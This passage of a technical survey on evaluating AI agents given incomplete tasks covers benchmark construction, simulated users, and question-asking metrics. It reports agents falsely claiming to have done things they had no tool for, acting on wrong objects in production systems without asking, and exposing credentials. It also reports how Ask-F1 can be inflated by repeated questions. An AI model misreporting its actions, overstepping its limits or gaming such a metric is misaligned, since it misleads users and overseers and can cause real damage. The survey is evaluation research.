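3. Remove one fact or blur it. "Please refund my kettle" removes the order number. "Please refund the older kettle" blurs it if she placed both orders on the same day.
4. Search everything else the agent can read for the same fact. The refund tool's description might use order A as its example, or a failed call on order B might return an error that rules B out.
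5. Keep the original outcome check. The correct final state is still a refund of A and nothing else.
6. Keep the untouched version as a control, and run it as often as the altered one with the same model, harness and turn cap.

Clues to the missing information are easy to overlook when building an incomplete task. For *AM-Bench*, a benchmark of incomplete office and computing tasks, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compare the two versions of each task across the request and every tool's name, description, parameters, results and errors. Even so, one sales-report task omits which data source is authoritative but still names the tool that reads it "task_read_primary_data". Huang and colleagues acknowledge this cue. The request also still forbids relying on two of the alternative sources.

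The control also helps rule out the possibility that altered tasks are just harder in general. In *EComAgentBench* (2026), a test of shopping agents, average accuracy fell from 51.8% on tasks with at most one implicit requirement to 27.2% on tasks with three or more, while adding explicit requirements had no such effect. This suggests that the hidden information caused the drop, but comparing two versions of the same task gives stronger evidence than comparing different tasks.

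### Who can close the gap

A fact that turns up in step 4 may be there on purpose, because the evaluator wants the agent to find it. Where the fact can be found determines what the agent should do.

| Who can supply the fact | In the refund example | Right move |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, by a lookup | The delivery notes show that only A has arrived | Read the notes, then refund A |
| Only the user | Both kettles have arrived, and only the customer knows which one she is returning | Ask, then refund the one she names |
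| Nobody | Both were gifts, the customer doesn't know which one broke, and the records don't show it | Decline, and name the missing fact |

The agent can't tell at the start which of these situations it is in. A sensible policy is therefore to check the records first, ask the customer if the records don't settle the matter, and decline if the customer can't settle it either.

*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests an in-car voice assistant on tasks with missing or ambiguous information. The agent has 58 tools, must follow 19 rules and talks to a simulated user. The benchmark starts from 100 complete tasks, each with a single correct end state. Its 90 "hallucination" tasks (the project's website lists 100) remove a tool, a tool's parameter or part of a tool's result, which makes the request impossible to fulfil. Its 50 "disambiguation" tasks make the request ambiguous and leave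 the information needed to resolve it either in the car's stored data or with the user.

The CAR-bench website illustrates two of these with a sunroof. The rules require the agent to check the weather before opening it and to open the sunshade fully. In the lookup version, the driver doesn't say how far to open the roof, but a stored preference sets it at 50%. The agent checked the weather, warned the driver about the rain, got a confirmation and opened the roof to 100%, because it never read the preferences. In the impossible version, the agent has no tool for the sunshade. It opened the roof anyway and told the driver that the sunshade was open too.

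An agent fails a disambiguation task if it acts prematurely and reaches a wrong state, or if it asks the driver for something it could have looked up. A wrong action counts as a failure even if the agent corrects it later, since a sunroof that moves unexpectedly can distract the driver. Failing an agent for a needless question makes sense in a car but would be too harsh for the refund shop, where asking immediately was only slightly worse than looking up first. A small deduction would be more accurate there.

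Kirmayr and colleagues ran each task three times. Each pair below gives pass@3 first and pass^3 second.

| Model | Complete tasks | Impossible tasks | Ambiguous tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% / 80% | 71% / 48% | 68% / 46% |
| GPT-5 | 88% / 66% | 82% / 60% | 68% / 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% / 57% | 45% / 31% | 46% / 22% |

Of the 50 ambiguous tasks, GPT-5 always solved 18, never solved 16 and sometimes solved the other 16. Part of the inconsistency on those last 16 comes from the sampling temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies. The providers fix it at 1 for GPT-5 and Claude in reasoning mode, while the researchers set it to 0 where they could. With only 50 tasks, each pass^3 figure in the last column has a margin of error of more than ten points, so the gap between Claude and GPT-5 could be due to chance.

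In about 90% of the GPT-5 failures on ambiguous tasks that the researchers analysed, the agent acted or asked the driver before it had finished looking for information. On impossible tasks, GPT-4.1 often claimed to have done things it had no tool for. GPT-5 was more likely to fail to mention a secondary step it couldn't carry out, such as a mandatory weather check.

In the impossible tasks, the simulated user knows what the researchers removed and also judges whether the agent admitted the limitation. Kirmayr and colleagues checked GPT-5's failures over five runs by hand and found that the simulated user's mistakes alone had lowered the share of tasks passed in all five runs by 6 to 9 percentage points, depending on the task type. They didn't check the passes, so wrongly awarded passes could offset some of this drop. Impossible tasks, like tasks that call for a refusal, need to be run alongside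 tasks with nothing removed to detect an agent that declines everything.

### Which altered tasks to keep

Some altered tasks reveal little. If the evaluator removes the order number from the refund request, an agent that always refunds A still succeeds 60% of the time. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, which tests whether coding and database agents know when to ask for help, admit a task only if it meets two conditions:

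- Necessity: when the agents have no way to ask, the reference models pass at most 5% of the time.
- Sufficiency: once the missing facts are back, the pass rate of at least one model approaches 90%.

The necessity test detects leaks and lucky guesses, and the sufficiency test detects tasks that were already too hard or that the editing broke.

If a missing fact has N equally likely values, a guess is right with probability 1/N. To meet the 5% limit with a single gap, the evaluator therefore needs at least 20 equally plausible orders in the customer's account. Combining gaps is easier. With three independent gaps, each with three equally likely values, an agent has a 1 in 27 (3.7%) chance of guessing all three correctly. HiL-Bench tasks have three to five gaps, and the answer to one must not reveal the answer to another.

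Confirming that a particular task's pass rate is below 5% takes 59 straight failures at the usual 95% confidence. If the true pass rate were 5%, all 59 runs would fail about 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). Ten straight failures would be unremarkable even at a pass rate of 20%.

Tasks that pass the sufficiency test still need the control. With all the facts supplied, the four models that Trinh and colleagues tested solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three runs, but only 67% to 85% of the programming tasks. So up to a third of a model's failures on the incomplete programming tasks could have happened even with nothing missing.

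The tests also affect how to interpret the results. A model released later may guess better than the reference models, so evaluators should repeat the necessity test periodically. Because every admitted task requires a question, the success rate doesn't penalize an agent that asks about everything. Evaluators need to include complete tasks to detect this behavior. The tests also exclude mild gaps, where a sensible person would make an assumption and continue, although these are common in ordinary requests.

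### Blurring the target by degrees

UnderSpecBench, the benchmark in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), varies how much information is missing. It has 69 routine jobs in software operations, such as deleting a stale branch or restarting a service, and each job is worded in 32 ways. The wordings combine four levels of clarity about the action, four about its target and two levels of "blast radius", meaning how far the damage from a mistake would spread. The environment and the correct result are the same for all 32 wordings. A program compares the system before and after the run to check whether the agent did the intended thing, acted on a wrong object or did more than necessary.

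The researchers tested five combinations of a model and a coding agent, all running without confirmation of individual commands. When the wording changed from a unique name to something like "the old one", the agents acted in 60% of runs instead of 71%, but they made many more mistakes. Among runs in which the agent acted, the share that did the intended thing and nothing else fell from 68% to 9%, and the share that touched a wrong object rose from 10% to 75%.

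The 9% is less informative than it looks because when several branches fit the description, only the evaluator knows which one is correct, so most guesses will be wrong. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that their checker, which accepts one safe action per job, may occasionally reject a defensible alternative. The 60% is more informative because in those runs the agent changed a system without knowing which object the user meant.

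The blast radius made almost no difference to how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would spread through a shared or production system. As in the refund example, the greater potential harm should have made agents less willing to act without asking. The comparison has only two levels, which differ only in wording, so some agents may have missed the cue.

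Across all wordings, the agents crossed a boundary in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted. The paper's abstract presents these figures as shares of all runs, but the shares of all runs in its results table are 27% to 46%.

Agents that held back usually asked a question or stopped after an analysis or a dry run, and they rarely refused outright. How often they asked depended on the model and on its harness, the software around it. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38% to 45% of all runs and DeepSeek-v4 in under 2%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness and 11% in the open-source OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness offers a more obvious way to ask, though they didn't test this.

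### AM-Bench and its seven versions of each task

Huang and colleagues studied the model and the harness together. They adapted 48 tasks from two existing benchmarks and wrote seven versions of each. One version is complete, and in each of the other six, one of three kinds of information is either vague or missing: the goal (what to produce), the context (which inputs and tools to use) or the constraints (what is off limits). In one task, the complete request is to count the lines in a file and submit the number. When the goal is vague, the request is for "a suitable summary" of the file. When the goal is missing, the request only names the file and lists the restrictions. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the altered versions, and the researchers reviewed them.

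Each of five models ran three times on every version in each of four harnesses. That gives 20,160 runs in total, or 2,880 for each row below. The last two columns cover requests for clarification, which nobody answered.

| Version | Completion | Compliance | Success | Runs with a request | Estimated gain in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal blurred | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 6.6 points |
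| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 24.1 points |
| Context blurred | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 6.6 points |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 9.6 points |
| Constraints blurred | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 3.1 points |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2 points |

Each kind of gap causes a different problem. Without a clear goal, agents mostly leave the work unfinished and break no rules. When the context is blurred, they search, using an average of 181,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per run, compared with 107,000 for complete tasks. When the constraints are missing, agents finish as often as they do with full information, but every finished run breaks a rule, which recording only completion would not reveal.

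The low success rate for missing goals should be interpreted carefully, because an agent that asks what to produce and then waits scores zero, as does one that gives up. For one pairing of model and harness, GLM-5.3 in Codex, Huang and colleagues examined the 112 runs that were unfinished but broke no rules. The agent had asked for clarification in 55 of them.

In every row except the last, the average success rate without any answers is well above 5%, so many of these tasks would fail HiL-Bench's necessity test. Some probably leak the missing information, and others allow a reasonable guess. They are therefore a poor test of whether an agent recognizes when it must ask, but they can still show how much missing information hurts performance, provided that each system has its own control.

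DeepSeek V4 Pro's results show why the complete-information control has to use the same harness as the altered versions. With complete information, the model succeeded 81.3% of the time in NanoBot but only 35.4% in OpenClaw, so OpenClaw was a poor fit for it even before anything was missing. Over the six altered versions, its success rate was slightly higher in OpenClaw (17.6%) than in NanoBot (15.2%). The alterations therefore lowered its success rate by 18 percentage points in OpenClaw and 66 in NanoBot.

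Success on complete tasks also did not reliably predict success on the altered versions. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average success on complete tasks, about 84%, compared with 82% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. On the altered versions, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 17.0% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Flash 24.8%.

### Valuing a question that nobody answered

To find out what a question is worth, an evaluator would normally have a simulated user answer it. That brings in the simulated user's own mistakes and its habits about how much to reveal. Huang and colleagues used the controls instead. For each run, let J be 1 if it succeeded and 0 if not, let C be 1 if it contained a request for clarification and 0 if not, and let F be the average success of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. The estimated result is

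J_clar = (1 − C) × J + C × F

Runs without a request keep their actual result. Runs with a request get the result that the system typically achieves with full information.

Suppose an agent attempts the incomplete refund task ten times. In four runs it asks for the missing information and stops. In the other six it guesses, and three guesses are right, so its observed success rate is 30%. If it succeeds 90% of the time on the complete version, each of the four requests counts as 0.9 of a success. The estimated success rate is then (3 + 4 × 0.9) / 10 = 66%, which is 36 percentage points above the observed rate.

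In AM-Bench, the gain was large for missing goals because nearly a third of the runs contained a request. For missing constraints, runs with a request gained almost 65 points on average, but fewer than 5% of runs contained one. Averaged over the altered versions, requests appeared in 27% of runs in the NullClaw harness and 9% to 11% of runs in the other three harnesses. Applying the estimate moved NullClaw from behind Codex (19.9% against 22.2%) to ahead of it (36.0% against 29.6%).

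The estimate generously assumes that the reply restores everything that was missing and that the agent then works as well as if it had known from the start. An agent that asks only about the output format is scored as if it had also been told which tools were forbidden. The estimated result excludes any rule the agent broke before asking, and the token figures exclude the tokens used in the exchange. The estimate can also be too low, because an agent that asked and succeeded anyway loses credit if the control average is below 100%. This made the estimated gain slightly negative for two of the twenty pairings when the context was blurred. On balance the figures are probably too high, and they cover only the questions agents did ask, so they can't show what an agent that asked more questions would have achieved.

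### Failing an agent on a rule it was never told

AM-Bench's most dramatic result is the zero for missing constraints, but an obvious objection is that nobody told the agents about the rules they broke.

One task is to find three meeting slots and draft an invitation. The complete request bans access to protected profiles and validation packets, and the description of the packet tool warns that it exposes credentials and isn't needed. The version without constraints drops the ban and shortens the tool's description to "Get the complete validation packet for this task". It also includes an instruction to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful", so an agent that follows it opens the packet and fails.

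The objection holds for this task. The researchers removed a rule and a warning, and added an invitation to break the rule. The request is therefore misleading as well as incomplete, and nobody can tell which change caused the violations. Their construction instructions allow but don't require such an invitation in any task. All twenty pairings scored zero, so the condition also can't be used to distinguish good agents from bad ones.

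The figure is still useful because the credentials are exposed no matter whose fault it is. As a measure of what happens when a user forgets to state a restriction, it supports Huang and colleagues' advice to state restrictions before anything else. The version with blurred constraints is a somewhat fairer test of the agent. It still bans clearly secret material but leaves the agent to decide whether the profile is needed. Agents complied in 47% of those runs and asked in 6%, although the tool descriptions still presented the restricted material as part of the submission process.

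A hidden rule is a fair test if the agent can discover it. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) applies this principle in 205 scenarios where the user leaves a constraint unstated but the agent can find it by exploring the environment. The best of 16 models passed 48.3% of the scenarios.

Suppose the refund shop requires a manager's approval for refunds above a certain amount. If that rule exists only in the evaluator's checklist, an agent that pays the refund without approval has done nothing wrong. If the order record contains a field marked "approval required", the agent was warned. In less clear cases, the evaluator can give the same request and tools to a few experienced clerks. If most of them would also pay the refund, the task needs rewriting.

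## Measuring when and what the agent asks

AM-Bench estimates the value of an unanswered question by assuming it would get a perfect reply. To test what an agent does with an actual reply, the evaluator must choose who gives it, and that choice affects every measure of when and what the agent asks. For example, if the customer with two kettle orders volunteers the order number as soon as the agent writes "Can you tell me more?", an agent that asks vague questions will score as well as one that asks precise questions.

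### Who answers

The most controlled option is to check the agent's questions against a fixed registry. For each fact missing from a HiL-Bench task, Trinh and colleagues recorded the fact and several ways of asking for it. The agent asks through a tool, and a language model (Llama 3.3 70B) compares the question with the registry. If the question matches an entry, the tool returns the recorded fact. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". The tool never writes its own answers, so it can't reveal a fact that the agent didn't ask for.

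The registry can still misclassify questions. In a check against human labels, 97% of the questions it accepted were on target, but it rejected 9% of the on-target ones. If these errors are independent, an agent that asks one good question about each of four gaps would get all four answers on the first attempt only 69% of the time (0.91⁴). The registry is also stricter than most people would be. It rejects very broad questions, and when one question covers three gaps, it fills only one of them.

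A free-form simulated user is a language model that knows the whole task and writes its own replies. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removes information from long office, programming and tool-use tasks, then gives the simulated user the original request and the removed facts. The simulated user is instructed to answer questions about those facts and otherwise to tell the agent to use its best judgement. It can answer a three-part question in full, as a person might. But instructions are a weaker safeguard than a registry, and the model can reveal too much or get a fact wrong. In CAR-bench, the simulated user's mistakes lowered GPT-5's scores.

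*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) restricts the simulated user's replies to "yes", "no" and "I don't know". The benchmark has 210 search questions, each worded to fit both an obscure answer and a famous one. One describes a team sport in which players hit a fast projectile and the other side tries to intercept it. Baseball fits, but the correct answer is Hornussen, a Swiss game played with a puck. Only the user, played by GPT-4o, has the details that distinguish the two answers. In each of ten rounds, the agent can search the web, ask the user a question or give its answer.

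To test how much the responder matters, the researchers replaced GPT-4o in that role with the agent's own model on 50 of the questions. Accuracy rose from 14% to 20% for GPT-5, from 10% to 14% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 6% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 4. It fell from 10% to 6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and stayed at 4% for GPT-4o-mini. The largest change is three questions, so chance could explain all of these differences.

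The form of the reply made a clearer difference. When the responder could answer in its own words, GPT-5's accuracy on the full set rose from 13.7% to 25.7% and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 11.7% to 17.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4's hardly changed (7.5% to 7.6%). GPT-5's lead over Claude nearly tripled although neither agent changed, so scores from benchmarks with different kinds of responder are not comparable.

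It is much less certain how closely the simulated users resemble real people. Deng and colleagues had two annotators answer 100 of the agents' questions from the same hidden details that GPT-4o saw. The agreement between GPT-4o and each annotator, corrected for chance, was 0.76 and 0.69, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what guessing would give. GPT-4o's answers therefore mostly matched what a person would say given the same details. But the annotators knew exactly what those details were and wanted nothing from the agent. A customer with a broken kettle may misremember the order, answer a different question or give up after the third one. None of the studies in this section tested its agents with such customers.

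Until somebody does, scores with simulated users are best used to compare agents that face the same simulated user. Before relying on such a comparison, a shop could have real customers answer the agents' questions on a sample of tasks and check whether the agents rank in the same order.

### What to measure

From the log and the list of gaps, an evaluator can compute:

- asking rate: the share of runs with at least one clarification request, reported separately for incomplete and complete tasks;
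- question precision: on-target questions divided by all questions;
- recall of gaps: gaps that the agent's questions resolved, divided by all gaps;
- Ask-F1: the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R);
- timing: the share of gaps the agent asked about before taking an action that depended on them;
- success recovered: how much of the success lost to the missing information came back through asking.

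Measuring how often an agent asks questions requires both tasks with missing information and tasks that are complete. An agent that asks in 90% of incomplete refund tasks and 85% of complete ones asks largely regardless of whether information is missing, while an agent that asks in 70% and 5% can tell the two kinds of task apart.

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so an agent can't score well just by asking many questions to raise recall. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a task with five gaps and an agent that asks 50 questions, four of which each address a different gap. Recall is 80% and precision is 8%, so Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%. The arithmetic mean would be 44%.

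A question about which kettle to refund is useless once the money has gone out, but an agent may also be unable to ask at the start, because many gaps only appear during the work. One HiL-Bench task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a racing database, and the agent has to look through the database's documentation to discover that nothing defines "quick". When Claude Opus 4.6 had the database requests and the question tool but no access to the databases, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. A harness that permits questions only before the work begins would therefore hide most of what this model can do.

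Success recovered requires three success rates from the same model and harness:

recovered = (S_asking − S_silent) / (S_full − S_silent)

S_full is the success rate with full information, S_silent is the rate on incomplete tasks when the agent can't ask questions, and S_asking is the rate on incomplete tasks when it can ask and get answers. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model to write questions about incomplete software bug reports. A coding agent solved 22.4% of the tasks without questions, 36.8% with the model's questions and 41.6% with the full reports. By the formula, the questions recovered 75% of the loss, which is (36.8 − 22.4) / (41.6 − 22.4). They report 88%, which is 36.8 / 41.6. By that measure, an agent that asked nothing would score 54%.

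### Ways to inflate Ask-F1

Precision counts every on-target question, including one the user has already answered, so an agent can raise its score by repeating itself. Suppose an agent asks eight questions on a task with five gaps, and four of the questions each resolve one gap. Its precision is 50%, its recall 80% and its Ask-F1 62%. If it then repeats one of those four questions twelve times, 16 of its 20 questions are on target, and its precision and Ask-F1 both rise to 80% even though it has learned nothing new.

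The remedy is to count a question as on target only if it resolves a new gap. The repetitive agent's precision is then 4/20, or 20%, and its Ask-F1 is 32%.

HiL-Bench's published results don't appear to have this problem. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.5 questions per task with a precision of 54.3%, so about 2.4 questions per task were on target. It resolved 61.2% of an average of 3.99 gaps, which is also about 2.4. The two numbers agree almost exactly for all four models in the main results, in both domains. Either the agents rarely asked about the same gap twice or the scoring software already counted each gap once. The loophole would matter more if someone trained an agent on the formula as written.

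A different problem remains after the fix. If h questions each resolve a new gap, out of n questions on a task with B gaps, then precision is h/n, recall is h/B and

Ask-F1 = 2h / (n + B)

Asking one more question raises the expected Ask-F1 if the probability of resolving another gap is greater than half the current Ask-F1, or h / (n + B). To raise its expected score, an agent at 60% should therefore ask whenever it has more than a 30% chance of a hit. This threshold depends on how well the earlier questions went, but not on whether a mistake would refund the wrong item or delete a production database. Ask-F1 is useful for describing an agent's questions, but the value of asking has to be judged from the harm caused by errors and the burden of interruptions.

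Ask-F1 can't detect needless questions on complete tasks either, because those tasks have no gaps to recall.

### HiL-Bench's results

HiL-Bench, from April 2026, has 300 tasks, half programming and half SQL database queries. The tasks contain 1,131 gaps. In 42% of these a fact is missing, in 36% the request is ambiguous, and in 22% two statements conflict, as when a request for statistics on northern California schools names schools in the south. The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three runs, first with full information and then with gaps and the question tool.

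| Model and domain | Full information | With question tool | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, SQL | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4, SQL | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQL | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, SQL | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 4.5 |
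| GPT-5.3-Codex, programming | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4, programming | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% | 4.7 |

(The paper's text gives 38% and 12% as the best results with the question tool, but its results table has 39.3% and 9.4%.)

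The low scores are partly a result of putting three to five gaps in each task, because the agent needs every missing fact to solve it. If a task has four gaps and the agent resolves each with probability 0.61, matching its 61% recall, it resolves all four in 14% of runs. It would do so at least once in three runs 36% of the time, close to Claude's 39%. Even with 90% recall, it would resolve all four in only 66% of runs. An agent would do much better on requests with a single gap.

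An agent with a higher Ask-F1 doesn't always solve more tasks. On the programming tasks, Gemini had the highest Ask-F1 and Claude the lowest, yet Claude solved about six more tasks out of 150 than Gemini. That difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

An appendix adds later models. GPT-5.5 solved 32% of the programming tasks, up from 1% for GPT-5.4, and 27% of the SQL tasks. Its recall was 55% on programming and 52% on SQL, so the main text's observation that no model exceeds 50% recall on programming no longer holds. Claude Opus 4.7 improved from 9% to 15% on programming and stayed at 39% on SQL.

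Trinh and colleagues also used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failed runs, and found that the patterns differed by model family. The GPT models mostly failed by acting on false beliefs. For example, when asked to find mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. Giving these models the question tool made little difference, because they seldom noticed that anything was missing.

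Claude Opus 4.6 was better at noticing the problem. It explored for a long time, using up to five times as many tokens as other models, and sometimes wrote that a task was infeasible but submitted an answer anyway. The paper reports this for 45% of Claude's failures in one category, but that is only nine cases, because the category had 20 runs without the question tool.

Among Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures in using tools on SQL tasks, cases where it never made the crucial call fell from 28 to 3 when it had access to the question tool, and wrong calls fell from 19 to 14. Assuming that the two conditions cover similar numbers of runs, the question tool prevented most of the failures to make the call and didn't add wrong calls. The paper claims that access to the tool made the model act, mostly incorrectly, but the share of failures with a wrong call rose from 38% to 82% because failures to make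 the call fell much more than wrong calls did.

### Asking too little and asking badly

InteractComp tests whether agents fail because they don't ask or because they ask the wrong things. The accuracy columns below show, in order, agents that could search and ask, agents that could only ask, and agents that received the hidden details.

| Model | Rounds spent asking | Search and ask | Ask only | With the details |
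|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 31% | 13.7% | 25.2% | 67.9% |
| OpenAI o3 | 15% | 10.0% | 12.9% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% | 11.7% | 15.2% | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11% | 7.5% | 15.7% | 59.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.3% | 7.1% | 14.3% | 64.8% |

GPT-5 was the most accurate of the 17 models when both tools were available. Removing the search tool raised accuracy for seven of the eight models tested with and without it, though only trivially for one. This is probably because searching uses up rounds and returns pages about the famous answer that seem to confirm it, so the agent can end up knowing less about what the user wants.

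Frequent asking didn't help by itself. GPT-4o-mini spent 74% of its rounds on questions and reached 7.1% accuracy, the same as GLM-4.5, which almost never asked. To separate reluctance to ask from lack of skill, Deng and colleagues forced agents to ask a minimum number of questions before answering, on a sample of 50.

| Model | Questions, no minimum | Accuracy | Questions, minimum of 8 | Accuracy |
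|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.9 | 20% | 9.4 | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.5 | 10% | 10.8 | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.8 | 8% | 8.0 | 16% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8 | 8% | 11.2 | 6% |

GPT-5 could evidently ask useful questions but usually didn't. GPT-4o-mini gained nothing from asking four times as many questions. The researchers' classification of failures is consistent with this. In 70.5% of GPT-5's failures, it answered after little or no asking, while in 87.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's, it asked and searched but still settled on a wrong candidate. Each question in the sample is worth two percentage points, so the smaller gains in the table are uncertain. GPT-5's gain is harder to dismiss, but its 40% is still far below the 68% it reached with all the details.

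These absolute scores probably exaggerate how often agents go wrong in ordinary searches, because the annotators deliberately left out whatever distinguished the obscure answer from the famous one. A real person asking about Hornussen would probably mention the puck. The comparisons between conditions are more informative because the wording is the same in each.

Deng and colleagues conclude that asking stagnated for 15 months while scores on BrowseComp, a search benchmark with complete questions, rose from 10% to 70%. Their data end with models from 2025. GPT-5.5's improvement on HiL-Bench suggests the stagnation has since ended, at least for OpenAI's models, but HiL-Bench tests a different kind of task.

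### The cost and quality of questions

LHAW shows that agents differ in how much they gain from each question. On MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark that is one of its three sources, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each solved 32 more of the 100 incomplete tasks when they could ask questions. Counting questions from all three runs of each task, Sonnet asked about six for each additional task solved and GPT-5.2 about fifteen. The paper reports that Sonnet asked questions in 73% of runs, but its total of 186 questions over 300 runs implies about 56%.

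LHAW's results include a way to check whether the gains from asking are noise. On the programming tasks, Gemini 3 Flash asked no questions, yet its partial-credit score was 7.0 points higher when the question tool was available, so answers can't have caused the increase. The other models' partial-credit scores rose by 4.9 to 8.1 points on the same tasks, and those increases may also have little to do with asking. GPT-5.2 also solved 22 percentage points more of the programming tasks outright, which is too large a gain to attribute to the same noise. Running an agent that never asks, with and without the question tool, gives this kind of experiment a placebo control.

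How often an agent asks also depends on what it is told about the user. In tests on MCP-Atlas, Pu and colleagues added a sentence about the user's availability to Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions.

| Description of the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy; interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 points |
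| Waiting in a live session to answer questions | 266 | 25.6 points |

The first 62 questions beyond the busy user's 124 added 6.6 points, and the next 80 added only 2.3. A shop could use this curve to decide how far to encourage questions. An evaluator should report the exact wording, since a single sentence was enough to more than double the number of questions.

A language model then looked for faults in the runs that contained questions. One run could have several.

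| Fault | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor question, mostly several questions in one | 97% | 77% | 63% | 52% | 45% |
| Too many questions | 38% | 22% | 15% | 12% | 8% |
| Too few questions | 21% | 25% | 25% | 27% | 31% |

Compound questions are the most common fault but possibly the least serious. A customer may prefer one message with two questions to two interruptions. Whether a compound question hurts the agent depends on the responder, and HiL-Bench's registry would answer only one part. Asking too little looks more harmful. Across all models, the judge found too few questions in 26% of runs with questions, and in 48% among failed tasks. The judge may have been more likely to find questions missing when it saw that the task had failed, so this is at best suggestive evidence of a link between asking too little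 and failing.

### Questions that users can answer

Even a well-aimed question is wasted if the user doesn't know the answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues studied this with 500 software bug reports from which they had removed information. GPT-5 and its smaller sibling GPT-5 nano wrote questions about each shortened report, and GPT-5 then sorted the questions into three groups:

- answerable: the full report contains the answer and the shortened one doesn't;
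- unanswerable: neither report contains it;
- redundant: the shortened report already contains it.

Answerable questions tended to be about things the user could see or copy, such as an error trace, a version number or the output of a command. Unanswerable questions were more often about the program's internals, such as the order in which its components run. The differences were statistically significant but small.

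In a later test on 250 reports, GPT-5 asked 5.1 questions per report, and the coding agent that received the answers solved 35.6% of the tasks. With questions from CLARITI, a small model the researchers had trained, the agent solved 36.8% with 3.0 questions per report. The difference in success is only three tasks, so CLARITI's main advantage is that it asks the user 41% fewer questions. Only 37% of GPT-5's questions were answerable, and CLARITI's were no more answerable. However, 26% of CLARITI's questions were about error messages and other signs of the failure, compared with 10% of GPT-5's, and an earlier analysis had associated that information most strongly with success.

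Answerability alone is a poor target. Before reinforcement learning, a slightly higher share of CLARITI's questions were answerable (38%) than afterward, but it asked only 1.5 questions per report, and the agent solved 24.2% of tasks, barely more than without any questions.

The full report is also an imperfect stand-in for what a user knows. Somebody who never mentioned their Python version can still look it up, so the true share of answerable questions is probably higher than 37%. But the person answering may have forgotten something they once wrote down. In a test with a registry, the evaluator could mark the facts that a typical user wouldn't know and have the tool reply "I don't know" to questions about them. For example, a customer may not know her order number but remember which kettle arrived first, so an agent should get credit for asking about the delivery.

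### Training agents to ask

Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, with rewards derived from Ask-F1. Each on-target question added 0.3 to the reward, and each irrelevant or repeated one subtracted 0.1. At the end of the episode, the agent also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. On a task with four gaps, a hit therefore adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, so asking a question raises the expected reward if the chance of a hit exceeds 0.1 / 0.65, or about 15%.

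The researchers used 120 training tasks in each domain and tested on 30 others. Precision, recall and the share of tasks solved all rose. A model trained on SQL also asked better questions on programming tasks and vice versa, although the gains were smaller. The researchers take this as evidence that the model learned a general ability to recognize what it can't resolve without help. Their reading is plausible, because a model that had only learned to ask more would also have higher recall, but its precision would probably fall. The reading still needs a test on tasks with no missing information, because every training task was missing some and the rewards gave the model no reason to learn when not to ask.

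Another approach rewards the information in the answer. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to write questions on behalf of other agents. The reward for question Q and answer A is

R = (1/L) × [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)]

G is a written statement of what the user really wants, L is its length in tokens and x is the conversation so far. The reward is positive if the exchange makes the true goal more probable in the model's estimate. In the kettle example, leaving out the length, a reply that raises the probability of order A from 0.6 to 1 gives a reward of log(1/0.6), or 0.51, and staying silent gives 0. During training, the simulated user must reveal a fact only in response to a specific question, or the model would earn the same reward for asking "Can you tell me more?"

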